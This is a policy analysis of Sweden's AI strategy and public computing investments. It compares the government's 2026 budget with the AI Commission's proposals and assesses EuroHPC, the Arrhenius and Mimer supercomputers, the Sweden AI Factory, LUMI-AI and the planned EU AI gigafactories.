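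The Swedish government has adopted the goal of ranking in the top ten for AI as a whole. In the foreword to *Sweden's AI Strategy* (2026), Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, add the ambition to lead Europe in computing capacity. On the index's measure, leading Europe would be harder than what the commission asked for, because Sweden would have to outrank the Netherlands, which was already seventh for infrastructure in 2024.

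### What the state has paid for

The commission wanted funding in an amending budget in spring 2025. The government sent the roadmap out for consultation that spring and presented its main package in the budget for 2026. TechSverige thought the consultation mostly delayed the work. The government proposed SEK 479 million for AI and data in 2026 and expected to spend about SEK 500 million a year from 2027 to 2030, according to a document published by the Swedish parliament. The commission had asked for SEK 2,759 million in the first year and SEK 2,391 million in the second. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the government also funds AI through its ordinary research budget.

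In October 2025, Slottner (2025), in *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen*, listed eight items the package has to cover, including the AI Workshop, the AI factory, healthcare and the National Archives. The Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency received SEK 100 million each to start building the Workshop in 2026, according to Skatteverket's *Målet för AI-verkstaden*. The National Library received SEK 40 million for its AI work, according to CENL's *Strengthening Swedish AI* (2026). That leaves at most SEK 239 million for the AI factory and the five remaining items, while the commission had wanted SEK 345 million in the first year for the factory alone.

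The Workshop started with SEK 200 million, more than the SEK 145 million the commission had requested. But from its second year, the commission's plan needs SEK 500 million a year, about as much as the government expected to spend on the whole package. To keep to that plan, the government would have to add money, borrow or charge users. The commission accepted some loans but wanted grants to cover the start-up, so that small municipalities could afford to join. The government aims to have the Workshop fully operational in 2030, a year after the commission's five-year plan would have ended.

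The Swedish Government released its action plan, *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, with the strategy in February 2026. Although the government says the plan deals with large parts of the commission's proposals, the result for computing is mixed.

| Proposal | In the budget for 2026 or the action plan |
|---|---|
| Training: SEK 300 million, then 25 million a year | No separate grant; money for NAISS, partly for AI, but no sum given |
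| Inference: SEK 200 million, then 25 million a year | No separate grant |
| AI factory: SEK 345 million, then 115 million a year | More money for the Research Council and Vinnova, covering part of Sweden's share |
| Yearly report on computing power | Not included |
| Status as critical infrastructure | Not included |
| AI Workshop: SEK 145 million in the first year | SEK 200 million in 2026 |
| Talks with data centres | Started; round table in November 2025 |

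Other measures partly fill the gaps. The Research Council will identify what researchers need to use AI and what stands in their way. The Agency for Digital Government and the Post and Telecom Authority will follow up the whole strategy every year, according to the Swedish Government's *Sweden's first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top 10 ranking* (2026). Either task could include computing power, but the government has not asked for the yearly assessment that the commission wanted. The government also plans a policy on cloud services for public bodies. If the policy settles which services they may legally rent, some will have less need for a state-owned inference system.

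The talks with data centres have produced few visible results. The round table was about AI and energy needs, and the action plan mentions no agreement on access for Swedish users. In April 2026, the industry association TechSverige was still asking the government, in *Bygg Sverige starkt för och med datacenter* (2026), to begin strategic work on data centres as soon as possible. It also wanted the state to treat them as basic digital infrastructure important to the whole of society, including defence. This resembles the status the commission had proposed for computing power.

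AI Sweden (2026) welcomed the strategy's clear goals but called for "substantial investment" to reach them. NAISS (2026) reported that the Wallenberg foundation, not the government, initiated the Swedish language-model project announced the same day, and that the researchers will train the models on Berzelius.

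## What has Sweden gained from EuroHPC and the EU's AI factories?

EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, has paid about a third of the cost of Arrhenius and is paying half the cost of a smaller AI supercomputer in Linköping. A Swedish AI factory has given companies, researchers and public bodies free help since April 2025, but its own machine will not be ready until 2027. The machine will have 400 GPUs and cost about a thirteenth as much as the AI supercomputer that EuroHPC and six other countries are buying for Finland.

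### Buying together and sharing the time

EuroHPC pools money from the EU and the participating countries, and had bought 12 supercomputers by 2026. A university or national computing centre hosts each machine. The AI Commission put the programme's total budget at €2.1 billion and described its funding as matching, meaning the EU adds to what the countries contribute.

The countries that pay for a machine control their share of the computing time, while the EU's share is open to users across the Union. If Sweden pays for half of a 400-GPU machine, it therefore controls as much time as if it had bought 200 GPUs alone at the same unit price. Sweden gains the time that its users can win from the EU's share, both in Linköping and on the other EuroHPC machines, but they have to compete for it with applicants from the rest of Europe.

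The commission thought that sharing would favour the countries at the forefront, because they would attract users from elsewhere, and with them talent and new companies. This is plausible for advice and training, where people meet, but less so for computing time, since a company in Lisbon can use a machine in Linköping without moving anyone there.

### Arrhenius, the entry ticket

EuroHPC covers 35 per cent of the cost of buying and running Arrhenius. The Swedish Research Council and other Swedish organisations contribute the remaining SEK 510 million, so the total is about SEK 785 million and the EU's share is about SEK 275 million.

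The commission warned that Arrhenius would do little for AI at first because it would replace the machines that Swedish researchers used for traditional scientific computing and was not optimised for large-scale AI training. This described the machine's purpose fairly but understated its usefulness for AI. Arrhenius has 1,528 GPUs, nearly four times as many as the AI factory's machine will have. If computing time is divided in proportion to funding, Sweden controls the equivalent of about 990 of them, which AI researchers have to share with other scientists.

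The commission expected Arrhenius to start in 2025. EuroHPC and NAISS inaugurated it on 8 September 2026, although some European users had started using it earlier. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs the programme, it can reach more than 60 petaflops and ranked 42nd on the TOP500 list of June 2026. It is also secure enough for research on personal data and for companies' own product development. Arrhenius therefore fills a gap left by Berzelius, which allows neither sensitive data nor applications from companies in their own name.

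Arrhenius also made Sweden eligible for an AI factory. Only organisations that host a EuroHPC machine can apply to run one, and NAISS met this condition two years before the inauguration because it had already been chosen as host.

### What did the commission want to pay for?

The European Commission launched the AI factories in January 2024. Each one offers computing power, training, advice, data storage and secure places to test new services. Researchers, public bodies, and small and large companies can use them.

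The commission wanted Sweden to host an AI factory because the EU would share the cost of computers and expertise that the country needed anyway. Small companies would get subsidised computing time without organising a joint purchase, which the commission thought they could not manage on their own. It also hoped that a factory would stop talent and companies from leaving.

EuroHPC had reserved up to €20 million for Sweden over three years. NAISS could have applied for support services alone, but it and the Research Council decided to apply for a computer as well. The table compares the roadmap's plan with the contract for the computer.

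| € million | EuroHPC | Sweden | Sweden's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: computer | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Plan: skills and support | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Plan: total | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| Contract in 2026: computer | 14.88 | 14.88 | 50% |

In its formal proposal, the commission wrote that Sweden had to pay "at least 50 per cent", which is consistent with the planned 60 per cent but doesn't show how much higher the share could be. The commission also wanted Sweden to pay €10 million a year for four years to run the factory, which would bring Sweden's total to €70 million. If EuroHPC contributed only its €20 million, Sweden would pay 78 per cent of the total cost. If EuroHPC also matched Sweden's payments for running costs, Sweden would pay 54 per cent. The commission did not say which it expected.

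EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in April 2026 that it had signed a €29.76 million contract for the computer with the French manufacturer Bull, and that it and the Research Council would each pay half. Sweden pays about €5 million less than the commission expected, for a computer with almost exactly the same total price. But Sweden controls only half of the machine, whereas the two-thirds contribution the commission expected should have given it two-thirds.

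At the commission's exchange rate, Mimer's price is about SEK 855,000 per GPU, close to the SEK 870,000 for Sferical One. The comparison is rough because the type of GPU and the amount of storage also affect the price, but Sweden does not seem to have paid extra for buying through the EU. The contract includes maintenance and is estimated to last 72 months, according to the award notice, EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of MIMER Supercomputer* (2026).

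The commission proposed €10 million (SEK 115 million) a year for running the factory, which is realistic if Sweden pays all the running costs but generous if EuroHPC pays half. At the running cost of SEK 10 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, 400 GPUs cost SEK 35 million a year. The factory has 75 employees. If they all work full time and cost SEK 1 million each, they would bring the total to SEK 110 million.

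### How much credit does the commission deserve?

The commission can take little credit for the bid, which preceded its roadmap. NAISS sent EuroHPC a preliminary expression of interest in June 2024 and submitted the full application with RISE in September. The roadmap appeared on 26 November, and EuroHPC chose Sweden as one of its first seven AI factory hosts on 10 December.

In NAISS's *Sweden wins AI Factories bid* (2024), its incoming director, Erik Lindahl, thanked the government, the Research Council and Vinnova for quickly arranging the Swedish co-funding. NAISS mentioned the commission only as background, saying it had stressed the importance of an AI factory. In *Sweden is establishing an AI factory with the support of EuroHPC JU*, the Swedish Research Council noted that the application covered several needs the roadmap had highlighted. This overlap is unsurprising, since the commission's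 text described the application.

The factory's chosen fields only partly match those the commission proposed, which also suggests that the two worked separately. The commission thought a Swedish factory could specialise in areas such as vehicles, forestry, electricity grids, cybersecurity, medicine and climate research. The factory chose life sciences, materials science, autonomous systems and computer games.

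The commission may have made it easier for the government to keep paying for the AI factory. The 2026 budget gave the Research Council and Vinnova more money to cover part of Sweden's share, and by then the commission's roadmap had put the factory on the political agenda. But the government had supported the bid before the roadmap was available, so it would probably have funded the factory anyway.

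### More than 230 clients, but no machine yet

The factory opened in April 2025 as Mimer. It became Sweden AI Factory on 24 August 2026, when it had 75 employees and had worked with more than 200 organisations, according to NAISS's *Mimer AI Factory becomes Sweden AI Factory* (2026). By October it had more than 230 clients, according to EuroHPC JU's description of the factory.

The staff help these clients choose a use for AI, prepare data, follow EU rules, train a model, put it into service, and apply for time on Swedish and European supercomputers. All services are free and open to clients from all industries. There are offices in Stockholm and Linköping.

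The number of clients shows that organisations want free help, but not how much computing power they need. A company that discussed a possible project for an afternoon may count the same as one that trained a large language model. To judge the factory, the government would need to know how many GPU-hours the clients used and how many clients later put a working AI system into service.

In *Mimer*, the factory's director, Rossen Apostolov, argues that industry now needs more capacity than universities do for handling large amounts of data and training models. He also says that small Swedish companies depend on expensive cloud services from outside Europe. He gives no figures for either claim, though the factory is well placed to supply such figures because its staff meet these companies every week.

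Until the new machine is ready, the factory's clients run their projects on existing EuroHPC systems. This benefits Sweden because companies learn to use the EU's share of other countries' computers. It also meant that the factory did not need its own supercomputer for its first year and a half of work.

In December 2024, the Research Council hoped that the first seven factories would have their machines running during 2025 and 2026. EuroHPC invited tenders for the Swedish machine in May 2025, received five, chose Bull in February 2026 and signed the contract in April. Installation is now under way in Linköping, and EuroHPC expects the machine to come online in 2027.

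NAISS's *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory* (2026) describes a machine with 100 nodes and a total of 400 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Nvidia presented this chip in March 2024, so it will be about three years old when users get access. NAISS and EuroHPC will each allocate half of the machine's time. The machine will have storage for sensitive data, and its software will let users work with it much as they would with a cloud service.

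Sweden's half corresponds to 200 GPUs, close to the 230 or so that the commission's proposed SEK 200 million for inference would have bought. The machine could therefore provide some of the inference capacity that the government did not fund. Apostolov's plan includes trials of inference services with large companies in the factory's second and third years, as well as trials of charging them for the cost. But the same 200 GPUs must also serve small companies, public bodies and researchers who want to train models.

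The machine will not end the queues at universities. Running continuously, its 200 GPUs provide about 146,000 GPU-hours a month. In 2025, researchers asked for roughly 717,000 more GPU-hours a month on Alvis than NAISS had available there. The new GPUs are considerably faster than those in Alvis, so each hour on them gets more computing done. But the machine is mainly intended for start-ups and other small companies, and researchers will get only part of the time.

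### A small machine or a share of a large one?

Finland's AI factory will get LUMI-AI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, under a contract worth €387.8 million, 13 times as much as the Swedish one. EuroHPC JU pays half, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pay the rest (EuroHPC JU, 2026). They expect LUMI-AI to have ten times the AI capacity of today's LUMI. Sweden has a share in LUMI but is not part of the new consortium.

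Norway, a country similar to Sweden, pays €20.4 million for just over 3 per cent of LUMI-AI. That share gives it more computing power and storage than the whole of Olivia, its most powerful supercomputer, according to *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) by Sigma2, which runs Norway's national supercomputing services.

Norway and Sweden seem to be paying similar prices, and Norway does not obviously get more hardware for its money. Norway's share of the €387.8 million contract, three and a third per cent, is worth about €13 million, while Sweden's €14.88 million buys hardware and maintenance. Norway's payment probably covers more than the machine, because it goes towards the whole Finnish AI factory, which has a budget of over €612 million. Sweden has to pay for running costs and support on top of its contract.

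The AI factory's machine and LUMI-AI differ mainly in the size of the largest job they can run. No job on the AI factory's machine can use more than 400 GPUs. Norway's 3.3 per cent share of LUMI-AI is equivalent to using the whole machine for 12 days a year, or a tenth of it for four months, if the operator allows such large jobs. The commission's main complaint on behalf of researchers was that they could not train very large models, and a share in LUMI-AI would have helped more with that than a small machine in Sweden.

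Hosting has other benefits. Staff learn by running the machine, sensitive data can stay in Sweden, and companies can meet the people who operate it. The Nvidia chips also suit Swedish users better than the AMD chips in LUMI-AI, given how few Swedish applications the present LUMI has attracted. Although EuroHPC will own the computer in Linköping, it is easier to reach in a crisis than one in Kajaani.

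Sweden could have done both, as it already does with its share in LUMI and machines of its own. A sensible combination would have been to keep the Linköping machine for small companies and sensitive data, and to pay for a few per cent of LUMI-AI for the largest training jobs. Swedish users can still apply for time on the EU's half of LUMI-AI when it opens in the second half of 2027, but with no guaranteed share.

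### Does Sweden want a gigafactory?

The EU's next step is the AI gigafactory, a commercial data centre with three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI factories. EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. Companies will build and run them, and the EU and member states will buy computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public sector as an "anchor customer", whose guaranteed purchases should persuade private investors to put in more than €20 billion.

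The Swedish state is preparing to be such a customer. On the day the tender opened, the government instructed the Tax Agency to help make the gigafactories possible, partly to make Sweden more independent, according to Regeringskansliet's *Sverige och EU tar första steg mot AI-gigafabriker* (2026). On 21 October, parliament amended the 2026 budget so that the government, or an agency it chooses, can make financial commitments in contracts for computing power. Sveriges riksdag's *Ändring i statens budget för 2026* (2026) states that the purpose is to provide access for research, innovation, business and the public sector. The next day, the government authorised the Tax Agency to enter the joint purchasing agreement with EuroHPC, according to Regeringskansliet's *Nästa steg i satsningen på europeiska AI-gigafabriker* (2026).

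Sweden could also host part of an AI gigafactory. In November 2026, Telia, Nokia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy-storage company Skeleton announced a consortium called AI Gigafactory Northern to bid for one. They want to connect sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden and run them as one facility, but they have not chosen the Swedish location, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). KTH is a research partner. The companies' press release did not give the cost, capacity or starting date, according to Evertiq's *Telia och Nokia vill bygga AI-gigafabrik i Norden och Baltikum* (2026).

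Spreading the chips over four countries makes it easier to find enough electricity. This works well for inference and many separate training jobs, but less well for training one very large model, because the GPUs then have to exchange data constantly and long distances slow that exchange.

One part of the gigafactory tender closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC has moved the deadline for the other part from 12 November 2026 to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to commit money. It wants the winners to start operating within 18 months of their selection, so Swedish users are unlikely to get computing time from a gigafactory before the second half of 2028.

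For the state, this is closer to renting than to owning. It avoids the foreign control that the commission worried about with American cloud services, but if the state promises to buy a certain number of hours, it risks paying for some that Swedish users don't need.

### The money that Vinnova could not promise

The commission also complained more broadly that Sweden gets less from the EU's research and digital programmes, relative to its population, than the other Nordic countries, including Norway, which is not an EU member. One cause was how Sweden handled co-financing in the Digital Europe programme, which has a budget of €7.6 billion for 2021–2027 and normally pays half of a project's cost.

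Applicants to Digital Europe had to show that they had already secured the Swedish half of their funding, but Vinnova could approve that half only for projects whose other funding was ready. The commission wrote that many organisations called this "something of a Catch-22". Vinnova had good reason to be cautious because it could not know how many applications the EU would approve. If it promised money to every applicant and most succeeded, it would exceed its budget. It could also commit money for only one year at a time, while the projects lasted several years.

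The commission supported a government proposal to let Vinnova commit money for future years. It also wanted SEK 160 million a year for co-financing through Vinnova and the Research Council, and a buffer of SEK 50 million. The commission's cost table uses SEK 160 million, but elsewhere in the roadmap it gave the annual sum as about SEK 200 million.

Suppose Vinnova expects half of all applications to succeed, and so promises SEK 320 million in order to spend 160 million. If 60 per cent succeed, it needs SEK 192 million and can take the extra 32 million from the buffer. The full SEK 50 million would cover a success rate of up to about 66 per cent. But the cost table includes the buffer only once, so Vinnova would have to refill it afterwards with money left over from a year when fewer applications than expected succeed.

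SEK 160 million is about €14 million, or only 1.3 per cent of Digital Europe's average annual budget, while Sweden has more than 2 per cent of the EU's population. To get a share proportional to its population, Sweden would also need companies and universities to pay part of the co-financing.

The state has found ways around the problem for the largest projects. The Research Council and Vinnova arranged the money for the AI factory before EuroHPC chose Sweden, and parliament's decision in October 2026 lets the state commit to buying computing time from gigafactories that do not exist yet. These were special decisions for projects with strong political support. It is unclear whether the government has also provided the SEK 160 million a year or the buffer, which would matter more to a small company with an ordinary Digital Europe application.
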